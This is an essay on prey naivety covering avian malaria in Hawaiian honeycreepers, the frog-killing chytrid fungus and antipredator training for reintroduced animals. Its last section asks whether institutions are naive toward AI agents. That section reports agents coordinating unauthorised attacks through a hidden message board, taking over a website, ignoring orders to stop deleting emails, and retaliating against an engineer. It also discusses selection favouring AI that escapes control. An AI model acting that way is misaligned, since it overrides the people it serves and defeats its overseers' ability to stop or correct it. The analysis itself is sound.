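In October 2023, the US government removed 21 species from its endangered list because they were extinct. Eight were Hawaiian forest birds, six of them honeycreepers. The last confirmed sightings of the eight ranged from 1899 to 2004, well before the delisting. Malaria probably killed off some of them, but the cause is hard to establish for a bird last reliably seen in 1899.

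### The effect of a single bite

Evidence from living birds is much stronger. In *Wildlife disease and conservation in Hawaii*, Atkinson, Woods and colleagues (1995) let infected mosquitoes bite young ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper, either once or several times. Later experiments exposed other honeycreepers to a single bite. Yorinks and Atkinson (2000) describe one of these experiments, on ʻapapane, in *Effects of Malaria on Activity Budgets of Experimentally Infected Juvenile Apapane*.

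| Species | Infective bites | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ʻIʻiwi | Several | 100% |
| ʻIʻiwi | One | 90% |
| Hawaii ʻamakihi, from high elevation | One | 65% (13 of 20) |
| ʻApapane | One | 63% (5 of 8) |

The parasites multiply inside red blood cells and destroy them. They infected more than 30% of the red cells in the ʻiʻiwi that died, and up to 50% in the ʻamakihi. The birds became severely anaemic, ate less and lost weight.

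These groups were small. Five deaths among eight ʻapapane are compatible with a true death rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%, so the experiments cannot show whether ʻapapane or ʻamakihi are more likely to die from the disease. The experiments may also understate the danger in the wild, where a weak bird has to find its own food and escape introduced cats, rats and mongooses.

Atkinson and colleagues could not infect nutmeg mannikins with malaria. People introduced these small finches from Asia, where birds have long lived with the disease. The result fits the idea that hosts with no history of a disease are more vulnerable to it, but mannikins may not be typical. *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship* (2026) notes that some introduced species in Hawaii carry about as many parasites as native ones.

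### A refuge that is getting warmer

Most honeycreepers now live only above 1,500 metres, where cold slows the parasite's development inside the mosquito. A mosquito that dies before the parasite matures cannot pass it on. Below about 13°C the parasite stops developing, and above that its development time is roughly:

days = D / (T − 13)

T is the temperature and D is the accumulated warmth the parasite needs to mature. Suppose that D is 90 and that 10% of mosquitoes die each day. At 15°C the parasite takes 45 days to mature, and 0.9% of mosquitoes live that long. At 17°C it takes 22.5 days, and 9.3% of mosquitoes survive that long. Two degrees of warming can therefore make mosquitoes about ten times as likely to live long enough to spread malaria.

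Field data fit this reasoning. Freed, Cann and colleagues found that the share of birds with malaria at 1,900 metres on the island of Hawaii more than doubled in a decade, as summers became warmer and mosquitoes began to breed nearby. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) warns that even small increases in mosquitoes can cause severe losses of birds.

In 2019, conservationists on Maui moved some kiwikiu, an endangered honeycreeper, to a restored mountain forest. *Holding the Mosquito Line* (Doucette, 2026) reports that birds fell severely ill or disappeared within weeks, and post-mortems confirmed malaria. The forest had far more mosquitoes than anyone had expected at that elevation, and the conservationists learned how far the birds' refuge from the disease had shrunk.

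The ʻakikiki, a bird from Kauaʻi, is now probably extinct in the wild. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) describes a study by Justin Hite, Lisa Crampton and Eben Paxton, based on monitoring from 2015 to 2022. Nests succeeded at a fairly steady rate, but adult survival fell sharply as malaria infections increased. If rats raiding nests had been the main problem, more nests should have failed. Observers last saw a wild ʻakikiki in August 2025, and 31 birds remained in captivity in September 2026.

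A disease that infects only one species often fades as that species becomes rare, because it runs out of hosts. Avian malaria in Hawaii persists because it infects many species, and it can spread even among introduced birds alone. Guam's snakes similarly survived on lizards while they ate the last birds. Hoodline (2026) reports that the 2026 study of pathogen loads used 4,218 blood samples from 34 bird species and found the parasite at 63 of 64 well-sampled forest sites. Laboratory tests showed that birds with very few parasites could still infect mosquitoes.

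### The ʻamakihi that survive infection

Some honeycreepers have nevertheless returned to the lowlands. In 2002, Hawaii ʻamakihi made up a quarter to half of the birds in three forests below 300 metres. They lived and bred there even though mosquitoes spread malaria all year, and they were more abundant than at high elevations without the disease. Blood tests indicated that 55% to 83% of them had been infected at some time.

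In *Experimental evidence for evolved tolerance to avian malaria in a wild population*, Atkinson, Saili and colleagues (2013) infected ʻamakihi from low and high elevations with malaria. The two groups developed similar numbers of parasites, but fewer of the low-elevation birds died, and they lost less weight and kept eating. This is tolerance rather than resistance, because the low-elevation birds suffered less harm per parasite but did not have fewer parasites.

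Nobody yet knows how the tolerance works. Atkinson and Paxton (2013), in *Immunological markers for tolerance to avian malaria in Hawai`i `Amakihi*, found that lowland birds have more natural antibodies, which are present before any infection. But antibodies usually attack the parasite, which would be resistance rather than tolerance. Genetic research has since linked malaria immunity in ʻamakihi to many genes, several of which regulate the immune system. Tolerant birds may suffer less harm from their own immune reaction.

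The lowland birds' origin also affects whether their tolerance can spread. *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient* used 12 genetic markers and found that lowland ʻamakihi were distinct from mountain ones. This suggests that they descend from a few lowland survivors rather than from birds that came back down the mountain. A later analysis across the whole genome found little difference between elevations. If the later analysis is right, birds are interbreeding across the slope and could carry tolerance uphill as the mosquitoes advance.

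Selection may not rescue other honeycreepers in the same way. A single bite from an infected mosquito kills 90% of ʻiʻiwi, so few survive to pass on any tolerance they have. Maui Now reports that fewer than 500 Kauaʻi ʻamakihi remain, even though the species is closely related to the Hawaii ʻamakihi. Tolerance in one species can also endanger others, because infected birds that stay healthy continue to pass parasites to mosquitoes.

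### Releasing incompatible mosquitoes

Since few birds are likely to adapt in time, conservationists have tried to reduce the number of mosquitoes. In the incompatible insect technique, they release male mosquitoes that carry a particular strain of *Wolbachia*, a common bacterium. When these males mate with females that lack the strain, the eggs do not hatch. Only females bite, so the released males cannot spread malaria.

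The programme aims for about ten released males for every wild one. If females mate at random, 1 in 11 (9%) lays fertile eggs. If released males are half as successful at mating as wild males, the share rises to 1 in 6 (17%). Females that have already mated elsewhere can also fly in, so releases would have to continue indefinitely.

Helicopters began dropping the males over about 3,000 acres of Maui in November 2023, and released more than 25 million in the first year. Releases on Kauaʻi began in February 2025. Doucette mentions fewer wild females in the traps on Maui but gives no figures.

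The birds have not yet shown a benefit. *Listening to hope* compared bird calls from 54 recorders in and around the treated area on Maui and in an untreated area. Calls of three honeycreepers increased from 2024 to 2025 in both areas, and ʻiʻiwi calls increased more where there had been no releases. The thesis concludes that it was too early to detect an effect. Many other things affect how often birds call, and slow-breeding species may need years to respond.

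*In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that the partners had received more than $51 million in federal and state money, but that how to proceed had become less clear. The Wolbachia Project's *Episode 2* (2026) reported on 1 December that the partners had paused the releases in Hawaii, but gave no reason. A pause makes it harder to find out whether the technique helps birds.

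The state also sprays Bti, a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae. *Updates* (2025), from Hawaiʻi's land department (DLNR), reports that enough Bti reached the forest floor to kill larvae in a 270-acre trial on Kauaʻi, and that the department had money to treat about 1,000 acres. The trial shows that spraying can work through a forest canopy, but it doesn't show whether fewer birds catch malaria as a result.

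### A fungus that stops frogs' hearts

*Witnessing extinction in real time* describes how frogs at a protected site in Central America died in researchers' hands in December 1996, although the forest was intact and the weather was ideal. The cause was *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a chytrid fungus whose spores swim through water and burrow into amphibians' skin.

A skin infection is deadly to a frog because frogs absorb water and salts through their skin. In 2009, Voyles and others found that the skin of infected green tree frogs moved less than half the normal amount of salts. The sodium in the frogs' blood fell by about 20% and the potassium by about 50%, and their hearts stopped. Sick frogs lived longer when the researchers gave them salts by mouth, which supports this explanation.

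Tadpoles usually survive because the fungus grows on keratin, a protein they have only around their mouths. They can therefore keep the fungus in a pond after the adults have died.

Frogs may fail to stop the infection for reasons other than naivety. Fites and others found in 2013 that the fungus releases substances that disable and kill lymphocytes, the white blood cells that coordinate much of the immune response. A frog's immune system could therefore detect the fungus and still be unable to clear it.

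### Has the fungus harmed 501 species?

Scheele and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the damage in *Science* in 2019. They concluded from published studies, extinction assessments and expert opinion that chytrid fungi had contributed to the decline of 501 amphibian species, about 6.5% of those known. They presumed 90 of these extinct and found that another 124 had declined by more than 90%.

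In 2020, Lambert and others replied that the data and methods were too weak to link the disease to so many species, and that nobody yet knew how many it had affected. Scheele and others answered that the critics were considering only part of the evidence. Many frogs vanished before biologists identified the fungus in 1998, so direct proof of infection is often impossible. They argued that in such cases it is reasonable to consider when and where a species declined and what happened to similar species nearby.

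The critics' concern dates back to at least 2011, when Heard, Smith and Ripp found in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the species that extinction assessments listed as at risk from it. Even a confirmed infection would not show that the fungus had caused a decline. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports at least one infected animal in 1,375 of 2,525 species tested. At least 874 of these are not among the 501, so many species evidently carry the fungus without a known decline.

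The number 501 is best read as an informed estimate. It could be too low because some losses may have gone undetected, or too high because some of the declines may have had other causes. Despite the doubts about individual species, the overall pattern is clear, because biologists in several places watched frogs die of the disease.

### New arrival or old resident?

Biologists long disagreed about whether the frogs were naive. The fungus might have been new to the places where frogs declined, or it might have lived there for a long time and become deadly when something else changed, such as the climate. If it was new, it should be missing from frogs preserved before the declines, the deaths should spread from place to place, and strains from distant countries should be nearly identical. If it was old, those preserved frogs should carry it, and each region should have its own strains.

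In Queensland, the frog declines moved north. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* dates them to 1979–1981 near Brisbane, 1985–1986 in the Eungella region and 1990–1995 in the Wet Tropics. Brisbane and the Wet Tropics are about 1,250 kilometres apart, which implies a spread of roughly 100 kilometres a year. But declines in three places would fall in geographical order, northward or southward, a third of the time by chance.

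Museum specimens provide stronger evidence. Cheng and others (2011) used them to find that the fungus appeared in southern Mexico in the early 1970s and reached Monteverde in Costa Rica by 1987, when frog populations there were collapsing. At El Copé in Panama, biologists tested frogs for several years before the fungus arrived in 2004 and found none infected. Frogs and salamanders from eight families died within months of its arrival.

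Genetic evidence supports this. James, Litvintseva and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid Global Expansion of the Fungal Disease Chytridiomycosis*, compared 59 strains from around the world and found so little variation that one bullfrog strain contained as much as all the others combined. They concluded that a single lineage had recently spread across the globe. In 2018, O'Hanlon and others analysed 234 genomes and traced the fungus to East Asia, where strains from the Korean peninsula were the most diverse. They estimated that the deadly lineage emerged in the early twentieth century, when international trade in amphibians was growing. They also found the fungus in traded animals.

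Brazil complicates this account because museum specimens show that frogs in its Atlantic Forest carried the fungus as early as 1894. The deadly lineage may still have arrived later, since a region can have its own old strains and be naive to a new one. *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic* (Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) links unexplained declines in the forest to an invasion by the fungus.

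Most of the evidence suggests that the fungus was a new arrival, at least in Central America and Australia. The environment still affects which hosts die, since the fungus grows best in cool, moist conditions. James and colleagues also found the same lineage in healthy and declining populations.

### Did the frogs change, or the fungus?

Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in 60 of the 501 species. A population might recover because the fungus disappears or becomes milder, or because the frogs become better at surviving it.

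The fungus persisted at Eungella. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* followed individually marked frogs there from 1994 to 1998, about a decade after the collapse. Eighteen percent of the surviving Eungella day frogs were infected, and infected frogs survived about as well as uninfected ones. But without samples from before the collapse, the researchers could not tell whether the frogs or the fungus had changed.

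Voyles and others (2018) compared samples of the chytrid fungus from the original epidemic in Panama with samples from almost a decade later and found them equally deadly. Skin secretions from some recovering frogs, however, inhibited the fungus better than those of frogs from before the epidemic, so the frogs had probably changed. Selection could explain this, since frogs with weak secretions would have died, but the study did not establish that the difference was inherited. Other species may have recovered differently.

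### Restoring frogs among the fungus

The Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog of California also survives alongside the fungus in some lakes. In 2016, Knapp and others reported that its numbers in Yosemite National Park had increased about sevenfold over 20 years. Frogs in the recovering populations resisted infection better, but resistance may explain only part of the increase, because the park had also stopped stocking lakes with trout, which eat the frogs.

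In a 2024 study, Knapp and colleagues moved frogs from recovering populations to lakes that had no frogs but still had the fungus. Over 15 years, many of the new populations bred and seemed likely to last for decades. Survival varied between lakes and between groups of frogs. This method requires a population that has already recovered, which many species lack.

Other frogs can clear the infection if they get warm enough. Waddle and others (2024) gave green and golden bell frogs, an endangered Australian species, stacks of bricks with holes in them, placed inside small greenhouses. The frogs chose the sun-warmed holes, where their bodies became too hot for the fungus, and many cleared their infections. The recovered frogs then resisted a second infection even in cool conditions.

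A heated shelter gives a frog a chance to survive its first infection and acquire immunity. The frog only has to seek warmth, not recognise the fungus. But the trials took place in enclosures, so they do not show how many wild frogs would use the shelters or whether populations would grow. The method is also unlikely to help species that live in cold streams and avoid heat.

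## Can naive animals be trained before they are released?

Some frogs that survive a first chytrid infection can resist a second. Conservationists have tried a similar approach with naive prey, exposing them to predators in ways they can survive before release. This training often changes how the animals behave, but few trials have checked whether it helps them survive.

Untrained animals can die quickly after release. In 1991, biologists released 49 captive-raised black-footed ferrets in Wyoming. Nearly all of them died within a year, mostly killed by coyotes and badgers, according to Science News Explores' *‘Boot camp’ teaches rare animals how to go wild*. In Pakistan, a reintroduction programme released 17 cheer pheasants in 1981, and foxes killed them all. The birds nested on the ground, and their upbringing had left them fairly fearless. Conservation Evidence's *Use ‘anti-predator training’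 to improve survival after release* reports that from 1982 workers chased captive birds into trees at dusk, and birds released after that appeared to survive better.

Ross, Letnic and colleagues (2019), in *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure*, report that only 123 of 380 attempts to move animals to new sites in Australia between 1880 and 2009 succeeded. Introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals. Naivety is only part of the problem, because captive-bred animals also don't know the release site and may wander long distances or starve.

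### Teaching an animal to fear a predator

The usual method is classical conditioning. A trainer presents a predator cue, such as a model fox, together with something that already frightens the animal, such as a chase or the alarm calls of its own species. The animal should then learn to fear the cue alone. *Training Captive-Bred or Translocated Animals to Avoid Predators* (Griffin, Blumstein and Evans, 2000) reviews the early research and reports that one or two pairings were usually enough. European minnows, for example, innately fear chemicals from the skin of injured minnows. Minnows that smelled these chemicals along with a pike later reacted to the smell of pike alone.

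Animals learn some dangers more easily than others. Young rhesus monkeys that watched videos of their mothers reacting fearfully to snakes became afraid of snakes, but the same method did not make them afraid of a plastic flower.

Conditioning attaches an existing defence to a new cue but doesn't create a new defence. Griffin and colleagues therefore expected it to work best for captive-bred animals whose wild relatives still face the predator. They expected less from species that had evolved without predators, or that faced a predator with an unfamiliar way of hunting. Trainers could in principle build a new response by rewarding each step, as circus trainers do, but this would take too long for most conservation programmes.

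### Does the training last, and does it save lives?

In 1992, researchers in Australia trained 22 captive rufous hare-wallabies with model foxes and cats. One kind of model jumped out at any wallaby that came close, while someone squirted the animal with a water pistol. Conservation Evidence's *Train captive-bred mammals to avoid predators* reports that the wallabies spent 27–33% of their time out of sight of the model before training and 37–45% afterwards. But Griffin and colleagues report that the response had disappeared when researchers tested for it again eight months later. Encounters with real predators might reinforce the training in released animals, if they survive the first few encounters.

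By 2000, Griffin and colleagues knew of only two experiments that had measured survival after release. Masked bobwhites, a kind of quail, survived better after training with dogs. Siberian polecats did not benefit, although they had learned to hide faster from a model badger after experimenters shot elastic bands at them.

Training with a live predator may work better than training with a model. In a 1999 experiment in Saudi Arabia, captive-bred houbara bustards trained with a live, muzzled fox survived better after release, but those trained with a model fox did not. In a 2012 trial, training bilbies with predator cues changed their behaviour but not their survival.

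Experienced companions can help too. Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, exposed captive-reared young prairie dogs to a ferret, a rattlesnake and a hawk, two or three times each over five weeks. Those trained with an experienced adult female became warier of all three predators than those trained without one, and more of them were alive a year after release. Their survival did not differ detectably from that of wild-reared young.

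### The Hawaiian crow

The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, survived only in captivity when conservationists released five birds on the island of Hawaii in December 2016. Three soon died and the team recaptured the other two, according to Big Island Video News' *Alala To Get More Training After Deadly Hawk Attacks* (2017). Native Hawaiian hawks had killed two of the three. San Diego Zoo Global's *Establishing anti-predator behavior in ‘alalā* describes how trainers then staged an attack by a live hawk in front of the next candidates for release.

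The next release went much better. Environment Hawai‘i's *A Year After Pu‘u Maka‘ala Release, All 11 ‘Alala Are Alive and Thriving* reports that all 11 birds survived the first year. San Diego Zoo Global's *Four Months After Release, 11 Endangered ‘Alalā Are Thriving in Native Forest* says that the birds could recognise and evade hawks.

However, all 11 birds had received training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The team had also kept together birds that got on well. The Wildlife Society's *Engineering a successful Hawaiian crow release* adds that managers fed the crows after release, which itself improved survival. Many of the crows released on the island later died, and managers took the last survivors back into captivity in 2020.

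According to Scientific American's *Hawaiian ‘Soul Guide’ Crow Returns to the Wild in Conservation Win*, trainers choosing five crows for a later release on Maui were less likely to pick birds that had responded poorly to predators in training. This makes sense if a bird's reactions are consistent, but researchers rarely check that. In *Identifying the most effective behavioural assays and predator cues*, Harrison, Steven and colleagues (2023) reviewed tests of antipredator behaviour in mammals and found that only 15.4% of the studies that tested the same individuals repeatedly calculated how consistent each animal was.

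### Two experiments with salmon

Fish are easier to test because researchers can release hundreds of them. In *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon*, Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen (2025) exposed Atlantic salmon to pike cues together with freshly killed salmon, then put the trained fish in outdoor experimental streams with pike.

In the first experiment, the training did not help. Untrained salmon already avoided pike, and pike ate only 5 of the 54 fish they could reach, too few to compare survival. When the researchers added a caged pike, untrained salmon reduced the time they spent in the pike's half of the stream by 77%, but trained salmon reduced it by only 23%. The trained fish may have become used to the smell of pike during training.

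The second experiment used younger fish and put a live, caged pike in their tanks three times. Over the following week in the streams, pike ate about a third of the salmon. The trained fish had a 38% lower risk of death than untrained fish, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 59%. The two experiments differed in the age of the fish, the size of the training tanks and the strength of the cues, so it is unclear why only the second succeeded. Klemme and colleagues found four earlier fish studies that measured survival in natural or semi-natural conditions. Training improved survival in two of them and made no difference in two.

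### How often does training improve survival?

*Predator-awareness training in terrestrial vertebrates* (Rowell, Magrath and Magrath, 2020) found 40 studies covering 29 species. Nearly all reported that training changed behaviour, but few measured survival after release. Conservation Evidence rates the effectiveness of training as unknown for captive-bred mammals and birds, with only two studies of each.

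*Transferring Translocation Science to Wildlife Conservation on DoD Installations* (DeGregorio, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2020) presents a meta-analysis of 108 results from 41 studies of ways to prepare animals for release. Only seven results concerned antipredator training, and at most six of those measured survival, since one measured movement. On average, training multiplied the odds of survival by 2.14, with a 95% range of 1.34 to 3.40.

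The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. If 30% of untrained animals survive, an odds ratio of 2.14 means that about 48% of trained ones do, not 2.14 times as many. The range is 36% to 59%. Training therefore has a substantial benefit, but six results are too few to show which animals gain from it. Keeping animals in a pen at the release site before freeing them, or rearing them in more complex enclosures, also improved survival. The ranges for all three methods overlap, so training is not clearly the best.

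### Letting prey live with predators

Katherine Moseby, Daniel Blumstein and Mike Letnic argued in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (2015) that training with rubber bands and stuffed animals on wheels is a poor substitute for a real attack. They knew of no case in which training before release had improved survival against an introduced predator. The successes all involved native predators, against which captive-bred prey may still have inherited defences.

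One proposal is to let threatened prey live with a few real predators for several generations. Managers would put sterilised, radio-collared cats or foxes in a fenced reserve with plenty of prey, and keep a separate population without predators as insurance. They would remove the predators if too many prey died, and otherwise gradually add more. Prey could learn from encounters they survived or watched, and the animals worst at avoiding predators would leave fewer young, so managers would not have to guess which traits matter. The predators might also stop prey from outgrowing their food supply, a common problem in reserves without predators.

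Moseby, Blumstein, Letnic and Alexandra Ross then tested the idea at Arid Recovery, the fenced reserve in South Australia. One group of bilbies had lived with cats for two years in a 26-square-kilometre paddock, at densities of 0.04 to 0.35 cats per square kilometre. The other group came from a paddock without cats.

The researchers first filmed 36 bilbies emerging from an artificial burrow into a small pen. In the first five minutes, bilbies from the cat paddock moved less and spent more time under cover than the others. After ten minutes the groups behaved alike.

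In June 2017, the researchers moved bilbies from both paddocks to a third one with more cats, and radio-tracked 21 from each group for up to 40 days. In the first week, 43% of the inexperienced bilbies died, compared with 14% of those that had lived with cats. Among bilbies whose fate was known by day 40, 71% of the inexperienced group and 33% of the experienced group had died. These percentages exaggerate the death rates because they leave out bilbies that lost their transmitters while still alive. The experienced group still survived better in an analysis that included those animals (p = 0.042). All 14 carcasses had cat DNA on them.

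This is some of the best evidence that exposure to an introduced predator can help prey survive. But each group came from a single paddock, so another difference between the paddocks, such as the rabbits in the one with cats, could have contributed. Forty days is also too short to show whether a population would last.

The experiment could not separate learning from selection. In a hypothetical group of 100 bilbies, half are wary and half are naive, and 20% of the wary bilbies and 80% of the naive ones would die after release. The overall death rate would be 50%. If cats in the training paddock first killed 30 of the naive bilbies, the death rate after release among the remaining 70 would fall to 37%, even though no bilby had learned anything.

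### Outside the fence

In one trial, burrowing bettongs lived in the same paddock as cats. According to Ross and colleagues, early trials of this kind significantly changed the behaviour and bodies of prey. But such changes do not guarantee survival, and reintroduced bettongs still persist on the mainland only in fenced areas.

The bilby trial doesn't show what would happen in open country either, because the release paddock was fenced and had no foxes or dingoes. In Australia's Gibson Desert, a few cats ruined a large reintroduction of mammals despite intensive predator control. *Harnessing natural selection* reports that kangaroos and their relatives, which include bettongs, may be so vulnerable that no density of introduced predators is safe for them. These trials haven't shown that bilbies or bettongs can maintain a population among uncontrolled cats and foxes.

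Training with live predators does not always make prey wary, as Jolly and colleagues found with island quolls. Toad training has protected some quolls, but a quoll is more likely to survive eating a small toad than being attacked by a dingo.

### The costs of training

Suppose that exposure to predators kills a fraction d of the animals, and that it raises the share of the rest that survive release from s₀ to s₁. More animals survive overall only if:

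(1 − d)s₁ > s₀

If survival rises from 30% to 48%, exposure is worthwhile only if it kills fewer than 37.5% of the animals.

If predators only remove naive animals and the survivors learn nothing, this condition can never hold, because any animal that survives both the training and the release would have survived the release without training. In the bilby example, 44 of the original 100 survive both, compared with 50 if managers release them all untrained. Selection therefore helps only if the survivors have time to breed before release. Bilby numbers did increase in the paddock with cats, but a species that breeds slowly might not replace its losses. Heavy losses also reduce genetic diversity. Ross and colleagues suggest exposing only part of a population, then returning the survivors to spread their genes or habits.

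Taking animals from a place that already has predators may be cheaper than training them. *Antipredator behaviour of a native marsupial is relaxed* reports that brushtail possums from a site without mammalian predators had weaker defences than possums from a site with them. But many threatened species now survive only in havens, where they may have lost their fear of predators.

Training may also teach an animal to fear the training pen, or anything with four legs, rather than foxes in particular. Griffin and colleagues recommend using several predator models in different places to prevent this. They also warn that animals trained in small pens may learn to flee only a short distance. To find out what an animal has learned, trainers need to test it with a harmless animal as well as the predator. *Designing anti-predator training to maximize learning and efficacy assessments* reports that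 many programmes lack such controls. Without them, training can look more effective than it is. Harrison and colleagues found larger reactions in studies that compared a predator cue with nothing than in studies that compared it with a harmless cue.

Even well-directed wariness takes time away from feeding. The bilbies may have lost little feeding time, since they relaxed within ten minutes when nothing threatened them, but Ross and colleagues did not measure how much they ate after release. In some species, growth may matter more for survival than behaviour. DeGregorio and colleagues raised 32 box turtles, half of them in complex enclosures meant to encourage natural behaviour and half in plain ones. The turtles in plain enclosures ate more and grew faster. Neither group avoided the smell of raccoon urine, and after release the turtles' weight affected their survival more than how they had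 been raised did.

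## Would human institutions be naive toward novel AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions in software or in the world. Agents can write and run programs, send messages and make purchases, often with little supervision. Several writers have compared them to invasive species, with the natives being people and the institutions they rely on, such as banks, courts, regulators, election offices and the teams that maintain widely used software. These institutions developed their defences against people, so they may fail to recognise agents or respond to them effectively.

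### AI agents as invasive species

In an essay inspired by carp, Unique Hazards (2023) predicted that AI would take over the open web like an invasive species. If people could not tell artificial voices from human ones, or match AI's speed and scale, they would retreat to private online spaces.

Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, made the comparison after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe how the agents created a message board inside OpenAI's network and used it to share security flaws and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

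Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a more general argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers choose which livestock to breed. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody is in charge, and the systems that spread best become the most common. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* adds that imperfect attempts to stop AI from copying itself would favour systems that are good at escaping control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

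These accounts are mostly about how AI might spread. In the predation model used above for Australia's mammals, losses depend on how many predators there are and how deadly each one is, and naivety affects only how deadly they are. Applying the levels of naivety to institutions therefore extends the comparison and is not an established theory. The table gives a hypothetical example of each level.

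| Level | What it might look like in an institution |
|---|---|
| No recognition | A bank mistakes an agent for the customer whose account it is using |
| Inappropriate response | A regulator blocks one copy of an agent while thousands of others carry on |
| Appropriate response, overcome | Software maintainers check every report of a flaw but receive more than they can read |
| Excessive response | An election office closes its online enquiry form to keep agents out, so voters cannot use it |

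### Telling agents from people

People are poor at recognising AI in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine, so a bank clerk with no reason for suspicion might do even worse. But banks seldom rely on conversation alone, and can also check documents, devices and account history.

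Some laws require disclosure to people. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people talking to them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. California prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. Neither law clearly requires an agent to identify itself to a website's software, and both depend on an operator who obeys the law and controls the agent.

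Even an agent's developer may not know what the agent is doing. According to a CNBC report quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website in spring 2026 and turned it into a message board for other agents. The public found out in September. By then, OpenAI officials had known for some weeks, which suggests that the company did not notice at first either.

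Institutions can also fail to notice agents they adopted deliberately. GeekWire compares AI entering organisations to invasive species entering ecosystems, with one small deployment after another until nobody is tracking a scheduling agent that is still running. An organisation that keeps no list of its agents may overlook one that does not belong, much as people on Guam overlooked the brown tree snake for two decades.

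### Safeguards built for human attackers

Many safeguards assume that an attacker works at human speed, in human numbers and with human motives. An institution could recognise an agent as dangerous and still use a safeguard that fails because one of these assumptions is wrong.

The assumption about numbers affects software maintainers even when nobody is attacking them. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a small group of volunteers and contractors protects PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. A team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team gives a verdict. This works well when each report takes an expert days to write. But Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. If five people could each check two reports a day, 10,000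 agents that sent one report each would keep them busy for 1,000 working days, or about four years.

Speed matters when a person is supposed to stop an agent if something goes wrong. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and ignored her repeated instructions to stop. Human approval is a better safeguard if the agent must wait for it before acting.

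Courts rely heavily on assumptions about motive. They often ask what a person intended, and the threat of punishment is supposed to deter crime. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, August 2026) reported on Australia's first known hack by an autonomous AI. A man had asked his assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. According to Furze's *Rogue AI*, the assistant bumped someone else off the waiting list. The man apparently did not intend a crime, and the assistant has no reason to fear prison.

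Fortune also reports that an agent published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. Maintainers expect some contributors to take rejection badly, but a person who does so risks their reputation, while an agent can start again under a new name. Courts could still deter the people who run agents by making them pay for the damage, as they do with the owners of dangerous dogs.

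### Outmatched by persuasion

Agents may be able to persuade the people who make up institutions. Experiments have found that AI can be at least as persuasive in conversation as people.

People may change their minds even when they can see that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. This resembles the third level, where prey recognise the predator but cannot escape it. Disclosure rules may therefore protect people less than lawmakers hope.

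People who change their minds after talking with an AI are not necessarily harmed, since the AI may have had good arguments. Persuading one person also differs from persuading an institution. An official who decides alone after a long exchange with an agent may be easy to influence, but a judge also hears from the other side, and many banks require a second person to approve a large payment.

### The cost of a ban

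An institution that finds agents hard to deal with could refuse to deal with them. For software maintainers, this might mean rejecting every flaw report produced with AI. Figures in the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) help show what maintainers would lose by doing this. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

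If we assume for simplicity that all of these reports came from AI and that each published flaw came from one report, about one report in eight was useful. The same reasoning applies as for prey deciding whether to flee, so reading the reports is worthwhile if missing a real flaw does more than about seven times as much harm as checking a false one. A serious flaw in PHP could expose millions of websites, while a false report wastes a few hours, so a ban would be excessive.

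This calculation assumes that the team has the hours to spare. If it does not, checking a false report delays the repair of a real flaw, which makes each false report more harmful. The team now uses AI to help validate reports and group those with the same cause, although a person still makes every decision. This lets the team handle more reports without a ban.

### Are agents really unfamiliar?

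If an archetype is a group of enemies that the same defences work against, agents have a lot in common with threats that institutions already know. A security update blocks attacks through a known flaw whether the attacker is a person, a conventional computer virus or an agent. A transfer limit protects a bank account from all three.

Corporations are another precedent. They are artificial, they can pursue profit in ways few of their employees would choose, and they can outlast their founders. Governments have long controlled them with audits, licences and liability for damage, and could use the same methods on companies that deploy agents. But a corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order or report it, and a large group of agents may include none that would do either.

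Guam's birds shared no history with the brown tree snake, whereas people build AI agents and train them on human writing. An agent's tactics will therefore often resemble those of a human fraudster or hacker. This makes existing defences more useful, but also makes the agent easier to mistake for a person.

The strongest reason to doubt that institutions are naive is that they can learn without being attacked. Nobody could warn Guam's birds about the snake, but a bank can read about an attack on another bank and change its rules the next day. It can also have staff practise responding to a simulated attack. But such exercises, like the training of prey, rarely create a missing defence. An exercise can teach staff when to switch to a backup system, but it won't help much if they have no backup.

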